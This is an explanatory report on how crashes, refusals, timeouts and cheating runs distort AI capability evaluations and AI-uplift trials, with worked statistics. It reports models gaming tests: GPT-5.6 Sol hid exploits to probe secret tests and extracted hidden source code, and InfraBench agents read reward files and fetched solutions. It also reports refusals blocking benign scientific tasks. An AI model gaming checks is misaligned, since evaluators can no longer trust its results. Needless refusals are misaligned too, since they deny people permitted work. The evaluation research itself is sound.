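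Models also differ in how well they recover. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors into software management tasks and tested whether advice on recovery helped. GPT-4o mini improved with a revised version of the advice, while Sol and Claude already completed the cases where recovery was possible. Temporary tool errors may therefore do little harm to the strongest models, but even these models cannot recover if the tool they need is missing.

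The effect of failing tools also depends on the task. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which the software randomly rejected 10% or 30% of tool calls. Tasks with more missing pieces to fill in and more decoys were the most sensitive to these rejections.

### Which faults make an ability look absent

The type of fault matters a great deal in the earlier example, where 60 failures gave an upper bound of 4.9% against a margin of 10%. Suppose three of those runs had crashed at random, a rate of 5%, which is close to Anthropic's error rate under strict limits. The other 57 failures would give a bound of 5.1%, still well below the margin, so the absence claim would hold.

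Suppose the 60 runs were ten attempts at each of six tasks, and one task's grader was as faulty as the one for sam-cell-seg. If the model could solve that task 53% of the time, about five of its ten zeros should have been successes. Five successes in 60 runs give an upper bound of 16.7%, so the claim fails. One bad grader distorts this result more than three random crashes because it affects every attempt at a task and rejects work the model has completed.

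Missing software and tight time limits can also make a capability look absent when they stop a model from finishing tasks it could otherwise solve. Faults that leave no visible error are especially easy to overlook. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a company limits the number of requests to its model, some scaffolds fail silently and the evaluation records a wrong answer.

Tool errors barely matter if the model recovers from them, and a run with many such errors can still be a fair attempt. Memory crashes may also matter little if they mostly occur in runs that would have failed anyway. A low overall crash rate doesn't guarantee that they matter little, since a rate of 5.6% could mean that five of the 89 tasks crashed every time.

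## What happens when invalid runs are left out?

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and got three very different results from the same runs, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with this type of scaffold.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

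P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied counterfactual pass rate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0% |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The same as in the remaining runs on tasks of similar length |
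| As successes | over 270 hours | – | 100% |

Unlike a refusal or a crash, cheating produces a submission, which may pass. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. But these runs don't show whether the model would have succeeded without cheating, so each scoring rule still implies a value for g.

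METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for measuring whether a model does the work it was given, but it is less convincing as a measure of ability, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved properly. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of these runs might have gone differently with other instructions.

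The choice of rule could easily decide whether a capability is judged absent. Suppose the claim is that the horizon is below 100 hours. If cheating runs count as failures, the upper end of the interval is 40 hours, which supports the claim. Discarding those runs raises the upper end to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the interval no longer supports the claim.

### Why discarding removed the evidence

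After METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data on several informative long tasks. The horizon is the task length at which a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, so long tasks matter most for a strong model. Without them, METR has to extrapolate the curve beyond its data, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on β.

For example, a model that completes 90% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 × 9^(1/β) hours. That is 24 hours if β is 2, 72 hours if β is 1 and 648 hours if β is 0.5. Results from tasks of 50 or 100 hours would quickly rule out some of these values, but more results from one-hour tasks would help much less.

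Discarding these runs may also have shifted the estimate. If the model cheated mainly when it was stuck, the discarded runs would have succeeded less often than the others without cheating, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high. If it cheated mainly where the tests were easy to exploit, the discarded runs may have been no harder than the rest.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks.

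This argument is reasonable for a threshold that seems far away, because a model only slightly better than its rivals is unlikely to automate a whole field of research if they cannot. But it assumes that progress has continued roughly as before, and it would be weaker for a threshold just above the current level. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

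### Rules for repeating and dropping runs

Evaluators more often have to decide what to do with runs that break. Four benchmark papers from 2026 handle them in different ways.

In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can repair and operate computer systems such as databases and storage clusters. They gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts at 12 tasks. If the set-up went wrong, they left the attempt unscored and repeated it. Once the agent could act, they scored every attempt, including timeouts and abnormal exits, so that an agent could not get another attempt by breaking its environment. If an agent left the system too damaged to check, they gave the attempt zero.

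Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated timeouts more leniently in *EverydayBench*, a set of 77 everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. When a timeout or an execution error interrupted an attempt, they discarded it and repeated the task until a run finished without interruption. They gave zero to finished runs whose output was missing or unreadable.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked agents to make 32 scientific programs run faster, with eight hours for each run. They replaced runs stopped by faults in the infrastructure or the connection to the model, but counted timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures.

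They also published a table of the unscored runs from the first version of the benchmark. Eight agents had 768 scored runs in total, and another 349 runs had no score because of faults. In 215 of those, the connection to the model failed despite retries, and the infrastructure cancelled another 108. About 45 runs were lost for every 100 scored, which a reader could not tell from the final scores alone.

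*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents establish the relevant facts before they act, for example before they issue a refund. It reports coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. Coverage was 100% in the main evaluation. The paper counts runs lost to infrastructure faults as failures when comparing scaffolds, but leaves them out of several other analyses.

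Each rule can distort the score in its own way:

| Rule | What can make the score too low | What can make the score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat faults from before the agent starts (Gao and colleagues) | Little, since the agent has not yet done anything | Little, for the same reason |
| Score everything after the agent starts (Gao and colleagues) | Outages count as failures | Nothing, as far as faults are concerned |
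| Replace interrupted runs but score timeouts (Liu and colleagues) | Faults mostly stop runs that would have succeeded | Faults mostly stop runs that would have failed |
| Repeat interrupted runs and timeouts (Huang and colleagues) | Faults and time limits mostly stop runs that would have succeeded | A slow model gets as many attempts as it needs |
| Leave lost runs out (Lin and colleagues, in some analyses) | Lost runs would have succeeded more often than the rest | Lost runs would have succeeded less often than the rest |

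None of these rules covers cheating. In InfraBench, one agent ran the grading script and read the files that contained its reward, and another twice fetched the published solution. Gao and colleagues kept the scores and disclosed the behaviour, whereas METR's standard method would probably have scored such runs as failures.

### Repeating a run until it finishes

Repeating lost runs has one clear advantage over dropping them, because every task keeps its weight. Suppose that a model solves an easy task in 80% of runs and a hard one in 20%, so its average is 50%. The evaluator plans ten runs of each, but faults destroy eight of the runs on the hard task. If the evaluator drops these, the expected pass rate is

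(10 × 80% + 2 × 20%) / 12 = 70%.

If the faults instead destroy eight runs on the easy task, the same calculation gives 30%. Repeating the lost runs brings the expected average back to 50% in both cases, if the faults occur at random within each task.

Often they do not, because a long run has more time in which something can go wrong. If faults occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, a run that needs t hours finishes with probability e^(−λt). Suppose that a model would succeed in half of its runs at a task. Its successful runs take six hours, while in the others it gives up after two. With a fault rate of 0.1 per hour, 55% of the successful runs and 82% of the unsuccessful ones finish. The success rate among finished runs is then

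0.55 / (0.55 + 0.82) = 40%.

However many times the evaluator repeats the task, the expected result is still 40%, because each repetition goes through the same selection. If the unsuccessful runs were the long ones, the expected result would be 60%. Repetition therefore protects against faults that affect some tasks more than others, but not against faults that invalidate long runs more often than short ones.

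The direction of this error is hard to guess. In EverydayBench, configurations with longer average running times tended to pass more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.45). But GPT-5.6 Luna took more than twice as long in the Qwen Code scaffold as in the Pi scaffold, and passed fewer tasks (13% compared with 21%). These comparisons between configurations don't show whether one model's longer runs at the same task are more likely to pass. To find out, an evaluator would need to know how long the successful and unsuccessful runs lasted.

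A time limit selects even more strictly, since it stops every run above a certain length. If a model succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a task and times out in the other 60%, an evaluator who repeats timed-out runs will end up giving it full marks. That score exaggerates what a user would get from a single attempt, but it correctly shows that the model can do the task. Another model might give up quickly in 40% of its attempts and spend the rest working towards a solution that it would reach just after the limit. Under the same rule, it would score zero no matter how many times the evaluator repeated the timed-out runs.

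Liu and colleagues sometimes continued an interrupted run instead of starting a new one. This avoids the selection against long runs, because the agent keeps its earlier work. But each continuation had a new eight-hour limit, so some agents had more time than the benchmark normally allows. In an earlier set of results, only 10 of 91 continuations took more than eight hours in total, so the extra time probably made little difference.

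For the second version of the benchmark, the researchers decided in advance which run would replace a lost one, and they used the replacement's result whatever it was. They also plan to release every run, including the ones they replaced. These precautions prevent a subtler error, which is looking for faults in a run only when its result is disappointing and then running it again.

### Three runs that a safety system stopped

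The same Accelerate Bench results can also give different scores under different rules. Anthropic's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of the 32 tasks after flagging the sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. The tasks involved speeding up scientific software, including programs for graph computation and plasma physics, so the flags were probably false alarms.

The benchmark score is the average share of the original running time that an agent saves. Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% with the three invalid runs counted as zero, and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. When Liu and colleagues replaced the zeros with Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the same three tasks, the score was 65.2%, which implies that Sonnet saved about 62% of the running time on them. If Opus would have done about as well, counting the runs as zero lowered its score by almost six points, and dropping them raised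 it by less than half a point.

The rule matters more for the comparison between the two models. Sonnet scored 67.4% on all 32 tasks, eight points ahead of Opus. On the 29 tasks that Opus finished, Sonnet averages about 68%, only 2.4 points ahead. About 70% of Sonnet's lead therefore comes from three runs that don't measure how well Opus can speed up a program.

An ordinary user might not have lost these runs, because Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, normally passes a flagged request to an older Claude model and carries on. Liu and colleagues configured their system to send every request to the model under test, so this could not happen. Their zero scores don't measure what Opus 5.5 can do or what the product usually delivers. Passing flagged requests to the older model would have measured the product well, but it would have mixed the abilities of two models.

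### When high coverage hides a gap

Coverage is useful because the share of lost runs limits how much those runs can change the score. But average coverage across many models and tasks can hide a much larger loss for a particular model or task.

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents judge an action better when they receive the evidence than when they have to find it. They planned 1,980 runs across ten configurations and scored 1,786 of them (90%). Six configurations lost no runs. The two configurations with Alibaba's Qwen model each had only one complete task out of 33, and Lin and colleagues reported no accuracy for either.

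The design magnified the losses because each task had six runs, covering three versions under two conditions, and counted only if all six had scores. The published figures imply that the Qwen configurations lost between 34% and 46% of their runs. If 40% of runs were lost at random, a task would keep all six with probability 0.6^6, or about 5%, leaving one or two of the 33 tasks. Using only complete cases keeps a comparison fair, since both sides contain the same tasks, but it can discard most of the data.

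Lin and colleagues also decided never to count a lost run as a refusal or as a correct decision not to act. In 175 of the 656 cases in their benchmark, the right response was to investigate and then do nothing, so a careless scorer could mistake a crash for a success.

### A filter that removed 27% of runs

Leaving out invalid runs can make sense for one question but mislead on another. To study how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. They removed roughly 27% of the runs in the original records because of other errors, such as sandbox crashes, failed logins and interruptions by the model's provider.

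The filter suits their purpose, because a failed login isn't evidence of how an agent behaves. But the remaining runs are not a complete record of what happened. Suppose that 60% of the remaining runs passed and half of the failures were timeouts. If the removed runs also counted as failures, timeouts would fall from 50% to 26% of all failures, and infrastructure errors would make up 48%.

Leaving out invalid runs could also have a large effect on an estimate of ability. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining 73% of runs, its success rate without faults could be anywhere from 44% to 71%. That rate is probably close to 60% if most of the errors happened before the agent had done much, as failed logins do. This is less certain for sandbox crashes, since an agent's own actions can cause them.

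### Missing pairs in an equivalence test

Lost runs are especially troublesome when an evaluator wants to show that two conditions give nearly the same result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scaffolds change the scores of six models on four safety benchmarks, and set a margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data. A scaffold passes this kind of test only if the results are certain enough to rule out an average effect outside that margin.

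Two of the three scaffolds passed, each lowering scores by an average of 0.8 points. The third failed, lowering scores by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts and sends them to separate model calls, often without the multiple-choice options.

Such a test naturally compares the same question with and without the scaffold. If one of the two answers is missing and the evaluator uses only complete pairs, the estimate leaves out any effect on the missing ones. Let m be the share of missing pairs and d the average effect in them. The full effect is then

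(1 − m) × (−0.8) + m × d.

If a scaffold lowers the score by 20 points on the questions it tends to break, its average effect across all pairs reaches −2 points once 6.25% of the pairs are missing. The scaffold would still pass, because the effect measured on complete pairs would still be −0.8 points. With a margin this narrow, even a small loss of data can matter more than the sampling error in tens of thousands of answers.

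Gringras ran 18 versions of the main analysis, varying three choices, one of which was how to handle unreadable answers. This is a good way to test whether an exclusion rule determines the result. Gringras also compared an AI judge with a simple search for refusal phrases, and found that the search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An evaluator who uses such a search to decide which runs to drop could introduce a larger error than the refusals themselves would cause.

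### When exclusion makes an ability look absent

Dropping invalid runs understates the success rate whenever g is greater than v, the pass rate of the valid runs. For the same reason, a per-protocol analysis makes a drug look worse when patients with mild disease leave the group. In AI evaluations, this understatement can happen when a model refuses tasks that are easy for it, as Claude Fable 5 may have done when it refused all ten protein stability tasks in DISCERN. It can also happen when faults mostly interrupt long runs that would have succeeded.

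Removing whole tasks can have the same effect. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks in version 4.0. Two were "saturated", meaning all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. The team removed another two because of refusals, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

Removing a saturated task improves a leaderboard, because the task is useless for ranking models, but it also removes successes. If a model solves 20 of 50 tasks and the evaluator takes out two that every model solves, the model's score falls from 40% to 37.5% without any change in ability. The team accounts for this in its version numbers, where a change in the first number, such as from 3 to 4, means that users have to run the benchmark again. Anyone who compared a newer model's score on version 4.0 with an older model's score on 3.0 could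 underestimate the progress between them.

Leaving out refused tasks has the opposite effect on the score. The model had probably scored zero on them, so its average rises. But its ability on those tasks remains unknown, and later readers may not realise the tasks existed. According to the Terminal-Bench team, refusals and runs in which a model exceeded its output limit still make up a large part of the remaining errors. Claude Sonnet 5 had particular trouble with that limit, and the team had not turned on a setting that would have raised it and might have helped.

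For an absence claim, even one missing task can be enough. Suppose an evaluator tests six equally important hacking tasks with ten runs each, and the margin is a success rate of 10%. The model fails all ten runs at each of five tasks and refuses the sixth every time. If the evaluator removes the sixth task, 50 failures remain, and the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

The claim passes easily. But if the model could solve the sixth task in 70% of runs, its average over the six tasks would be at least 11.7%, which is above the margin. Even if the evaluator treats the 50 failures as a fair sample of the five tasks, they must show that g on the sixth task is below about 31% to support the original claim.

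The reason for removing a task therefore matters. Liu and colleagues removed three candidate tasks because their scoring programs gave every submission zero, however good it was. That decision didn't depend on any model's behaviour, so it could not favour one model over another. It did narrow the range of tasks in the benchmark, and claims based on the remaining 32 should be equally narrow. But when an evaluator removes a task because a model refused it, the model's behaviour has determined what the test covers.

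## What does intention-to-treat analysis do in trials of people using AI?

Some capability evaluations test people instead of models. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI system or ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how many in each group complete a task. The improvement from using the AI is called uplift. If some people ignore their assignment, intention-to-treat analysis can dilute the measured uplift, just as it dilutes a difference between two drugs. A smaller measured uplift helps a company that wants to show that its model gives novices little dangerous help.

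### How uplift gets diluted

Suppose an AI system raises the chance of completing a task by 15 percentage points for anyone who uses it. If everyone in the AI group uses it and nobody in the control group does, the expected difference between the groups is 15 points. If only 60% of the AI group use it, the difference falls to 9 points. If 20% of the control group also use it, perhaps on their own phones, that group gains 3 points and the difference falls to 6.

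Refusals can shrink it further. If the system refuses to help a third of the people who consult it, and they do as well as if they had never asked, the expected difference is

(60% − 20%) × 2/3 × 15 = 4 points.

People can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the question or trying another model, which an automated test may not allow. But they may also waste hours on the attempt and end up worse off than people without the AI. As in automated tests, whether to count the refusals depends on who will be using the model.

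### Correcting for who used the AI

The standard correction, the simplest of the instrumental variable methods used in drug trials, divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. In the example without refusals, this gives

6 / (0.60 − 0.20) = 15 points.

Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of people. In the example, 20% would use AI in either group, 40% would use it in neither, and the other 40%, whom statisticians call compliers, would use it only if assigned to it. The assignment makes no difference to the first two kinds of people, so the whole 6 points must come from the compliers, who gained 15 points on average.

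The correction assumes that the assignment affects results only through the use of AI. Training only the AI group would violate this assumption, as would disappointment that made the control group try less hard. The correction also assumes that nobody would do the opposite of their assignment whichever group they were in, and that the groups don't influence each other, for example by sharing answers.

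The correction also treats use as all or nothing, so a control participant who secretly asks one question counts the same as someone who uses the AI every day. Suppose the 20% who would use AI in either group do 5 points better with full access than with occasional secret use. They then account for 0.20 × 5 = 1 of the 6 points, and the effect on the compliers is 5 / 0.40 = 12.5 points instead of 15.

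The correction also doesn't account for refusals, because people whom the system refused still count as users. With refusals, the measured difference of 4 points therefore becomes 4 / 0.40 = 10 points.

Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only to compliers. The trial can't show how people who never use the AI would have done with it. It also can't measure the full effect on people who use AI even when the rules forbid it. These people may resemble a determined attacker more than compliers do.

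The correction scales the confidence interval along with the estimate. If the 6-point difference had an interval from −2 to 14, the corrected interval would run from −5 to 35. An evaluator with a margin of 15 points would accept the claim that the benefit is absent on the first interval and reject it on the second. The correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for a benefit, since both intervals include zero.

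### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials.

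The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9).

This was an intention-to-treat analysis of all 153 participants, with a treatment policy strategy for those who withdrew or broke the rules. Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 64 in each group. The difference was almost the same, −1.6 points, because all nine successful participants had attended regularly.

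The two analyses differed more on the cell-growing task. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The published figures imply that only 2 of the 13 irregular attenders in the AI group and 2 of the 12 in the internet group succeeded. Because irregular attenders rarely succeeded in either group, including them reduced the difference from 17 percentage points to 14.

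The per-protocol result isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since AI access could have affected who kept attending. Its AI group could also include people who never used AI, because the only requirement besides attendance was one recorded interaction with the tools provided, and a web search counted.

### How much the participants used AI

Almost everyone in the AI group used the tools. Two of the 77 people withdrew within 48 hours without opening them. The group averaged 23 prompts per day, although individual use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

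The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, and two said they had used it in up to a quarter of their sessions. The other seven did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any conclusions.

The models ran without safety classifiers, which removed one source of refusals, but Hong and colleagues don't report how often the models themselves refused.

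These figures allow a rough correction of the primary result, counting anyone who used an AI tool at least once as a user:

| Assumption about the control group | Difference in use | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| The 69 survey answers represent the whole group | 92 points | −1.5 points | −10.8 to 7.5 |
| All seven people without an answer also used AI | 83 points | −1.7 points | −11.9 to 8.3 |

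The correction makes little difference because nearly everyone followed their assignment. It also can't turn the result into a benefit, because dividing a negative number by a positive fraction makes it more negative.

A stricter definition of use would matter more. If only 60% of the AI group had used the models seriously, and nobody in the internet group had, the upper limit would rise to 11.5 points. It is unclear whether serious use helped. People who used more tokens per session had somewhat higher odds of growing cells successfully, but the estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

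### Nine successes and a wide interval

The wide interval limits the primary result far more than dilution does. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

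The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to show that any benefit was below a margin. Whether the result supports a claim that the benefit is absent therefore depends on a margin that someone else would have to choose. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. With that margin, the result supports the claim, since even the corrected upper limit of 8.3 points is well below 15.

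The claim fails if the margin is a doubling of the success rate, because the ratio of the two groups' success rates was 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2. When few people succeed without help, a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio. An increase from 1% to 3% is 2 points, but if a thousand people tried, about 30 would succeed instead of 10. An evaluator worried about many people attempting something dangerous should be careful with a margin in percentage points.

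Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a probability for each possible effect. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is above 1 even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model also uses results from the other tasks. The analysis was post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. But the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling.

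### Using AI and using it well

A participant can use an AI system every day and still get little out of it. The METR post points out that such trials measure a model's capability together with people's ability to use it. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems with an experiment. Dividing the measured effect by the share of participants who used the AI can't correct for poor use.

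In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's capability people leave unused. They gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks, with or without AI. Models working alone often outscored novices who had AI. On one test of laboratory methods, the best model scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25%, and experts without AI scored 33%. A trial of novices can therefore show much less than the model's full ability, even if everyone in the AI group uses the model.

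Zhang and colleagues still found a large uplift. Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.5 times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios.

The trial was less strictly controlled than the laboratory one. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, so their assignment wasn't random. The testing platform recorded AI use within it, but the researchers can't rule out that people in the control condition used AI elsewhere. Such use would have reduced the measured uplift, so it can't explain a large positive result, but the uncertainty would have been a serious problem if the study had found no uplift.

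Dilution also can't explain much of the difference between the two trials. Both used leading models from about the same period, and few people in the laboratory trial ignored their assignment. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, since answering questions on a computer doesn't require the manual skills that laboratory work does.

The study's figures can't show how much refusals reduced the uplift. Among participants with AI, 89.6% gave written responses with no sign of difficulty getting dangerous information despite the safeguards. The abstract describes them as having "reported little difficulty", but the published list of follow-up questions did not ask about safeguards. An automated analysis also found signs of refusals by AI in responses from 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without. The second group was not supposed to use AI, so either the analysis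 made many mistakes or some of them used it anyway.

### Excluding people after assignment

Other trials give up some of the protection of random assignment by dropping participants later. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had no AI, unrestricted AI or guided AI. The researchers assigned 50 students to these groups but analysed only 37, because they excluded anyone who missed two or more topics. The groups lost four, five and four students respectively.

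Even with equal dropout in both groups, the remaining students may not be comparable. Struggling students might drop out of the group without AI, while students who find the course easy might drop out of the group with it. This would make AI look less helpful than it was. Since 49 of the 50 students had at least one later practice or quiz result, the researchers could also have run an analysis that included nearly everyone.

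*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a different design to test whether AI helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with AI, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second day. The researchers could therefore compare the work of each person in the third group before and after they had AI. But no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day.

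Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They count uplift as material only if the difference is statistically significant, so failing to confirm it for the other three kinds of weapon does not show that the model gave little help.

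## What must an evaluator report before claiming that a capability is absent?

Readers can judge a claim that a capability is absent only if they know how every planned run ended. Evaluators should therefore publish counts of successes, valid failures, refusals, crashes, tool faults and timeouts, along with any runs they excluded or repeated. The software usually records crashes and timeouts, but somebody has to find refusals in the transcripts, which takes more work.

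### A count of every planned run

Agarwal and Jain (2026) report such a count in *FIRE*. They tested whether automatic instructions, mostly short reminders triggered in situations that had led to earlier failures, make AI agents more reliable. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each attempted 87 Terminal-Bench tasks twice. One version, Terra, made 174 attempts without reminders, of which 112 passed, 58 ended when the agent gave up, two failed, one timed out and one crashed. Timeouts and crashes can therefore explain at most two of the 62 unsuccessful attempts.

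The 58 give-ups are harder to classify. In a smaller test, Sol had 14 unsuccessful attempts without reminders, and Agarwal and Jain count all 14 as give-ups. One of their examples is an agent that stopped because it mistakenly concluded that it had started a server. The category therefore seems to include both soft refusals and ordinary mistakes, which an evaluator needs to distinguish before claiming that a capability is absent.

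The outcome counts should also add up to the number of planned runs. Sol's counts add up to 175 without reminders and 176 with them, but there were 174 attempts in each case, so some attempts may appear under two headings. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Wang (2026) plan a study of 47,520 runs that would prevent this. They assign every request exactly one of 12 outcomes, using an order of precedence fixed in advance if several fit.

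When an evaluator repeats a run, the report needs to include both the original outcome and the result that replaced it. Otherwise, a test that lost half its runs and repeated them looks the same as one that lost none.

### The value of g at which the claim fails

The count gives the share of invalid runs, b. If s is the success rate with invalid runs scored as failures, the true rate is s + bg, and the claim fails once this exceeds the margin M. That happens when

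g > (M − s) / b.

With a scored success rate of 2%, 20% invalid runs and a margin of 10%, the claim fails once g exceeds 8/20, or 40%. This ignores sampling error, which leaves less room. The table replaces the success rate of the valid runs with its 95% upper bound and treats the share of invalid runs as fixed:

| Planned runs | Successes | Invalid runs | Claim fails if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
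| 50 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 2 | 20 | 19% |
| 200 | 4 | 40 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 36% |

This check requires no extra runs and gives readers a specific question to debate. In the example, 2.5% of the valid runs succeeded. If the invalid runs crashed at random, g should also be about 2.5%, and the claim is safe in all but the smallest test. If a faulty grader rejected correct answers, or the model refused tasks it could do, g could easily be above 40%. An evaluator should therefore report the share of runs lost to each cause. If 5% of runs crashed at random and 15% ended in refusal, the claim would hold, ignoring sampling error, unless g for the refusals exceeded about 52%.

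The worst case counts every invalid run as a success. In this example, that gives a success rate of 22%, so the claim fails. The claim can hold in the worst case only if the share of invalid runs is smaller than the gap between the score and the margin, which is 8 points here. Sampling error narrows that gap, so with four successes in 200 runs, the claim could hold with at most eight invalid runs, or 4%.

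When the worst-case range is too wide, the evaluator needs evidence about g or has to drop the claim. Zhu and Wang plan to apply a worst-case range to missing measurements of time and energy, assuming that each missing value could lie anywhere between zero and a maximum fixed in advance. They will claim that one language is more efficient than another only if the result holds at every extreme.

### METR's guidelines on failures that don't count

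METR first published guidelines on handling such runs in 2024, and they are part of its resources for testing autonomous capabilities. The guidelines are meant to produce a score for what a model could do after moderate further work on its training, prompts and tools. METR aims higher than the model's performance as delivered because somebody could steal the model and retrain it, users will try many ways to get more out of it, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the particular tests.

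Evaluators first improve the model's set-up on a set of practice tasks. They then run the final test and sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to underlying ability, with an easy fix that works on almost any task | Refusals, crashes, faulty scoring, instructions cut off by a bug, giving up with plenty of budget left | Corrects every case |
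| Real: no obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, trouble using earlier information | Counts it as a failure, after trying to reduce such failures on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff: an easy fix for one task that may cause problems on others | Careful checking that uses up the budget, a browser that cannot read certain websites | Corrects every case, or fixes the main causes on the practice tasks and counts the rest as failures |

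To correct a spurious failure, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure and continue the run from that point, or count the run as a success. Rerunning and patching provide evidence about g, and patching also keeps the model's earlier work. Counting the run as a success sets g to 100%. This takes the least work and is the most cautious option for an absence claim, but it quickly becomes unusable as the number of invalid runs grows.

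The boundary between the three kinds is not always clear. Agarwal and Jain describe agents that wrote a working server but started it in a way that made it shut down when their session ended. On two such tasks, Sol failed all three attempts without a reminder to start the server separately and test it, and passed all three with one. The reminder would be irrelevant to most tasks, so this looks like a tradeoff. An evaluator who classed it as a real failure might have concluded that both tasks were beyond the model.

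METR offers a test for spurious failures that come from a model's habits. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct them, and the model should err consistently in the same direction, for example by always assuming that a task is easier than it is.

Under the guidelines, an evaluator's choices about which runs to exclude or repeat should also not lower the total score, and METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence that somebody is gaming the test. Otherwise, a developer who wants a low score could look for faults only in the successful runs. For example, five successes in 60 runs give an upper bound of 16.7% on the success rate, but excluding four of those successes leaves one in 56 runs and lowers the bound to 8.2%.

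An evaluator who follows this rule reruns doubtful failures but not doubtful successes, and so will tend to overstate the model's ability. That is the safer error when the claim is that a capability is absent, but it would be unfair in a comparison with a model whose doubtful failures were not rerun.

METR estimates that a small, experienced team could do the whole procedure within a month, and warns that finding and correcting failures takes a lot of work. The result can still be too low if evaluators miss failures that are easy to fix, or too high if they wrongly class real failures as spurious. When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described them as reasoned guesses. Outside evaluators may have less than a month, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5.

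### What METR does now

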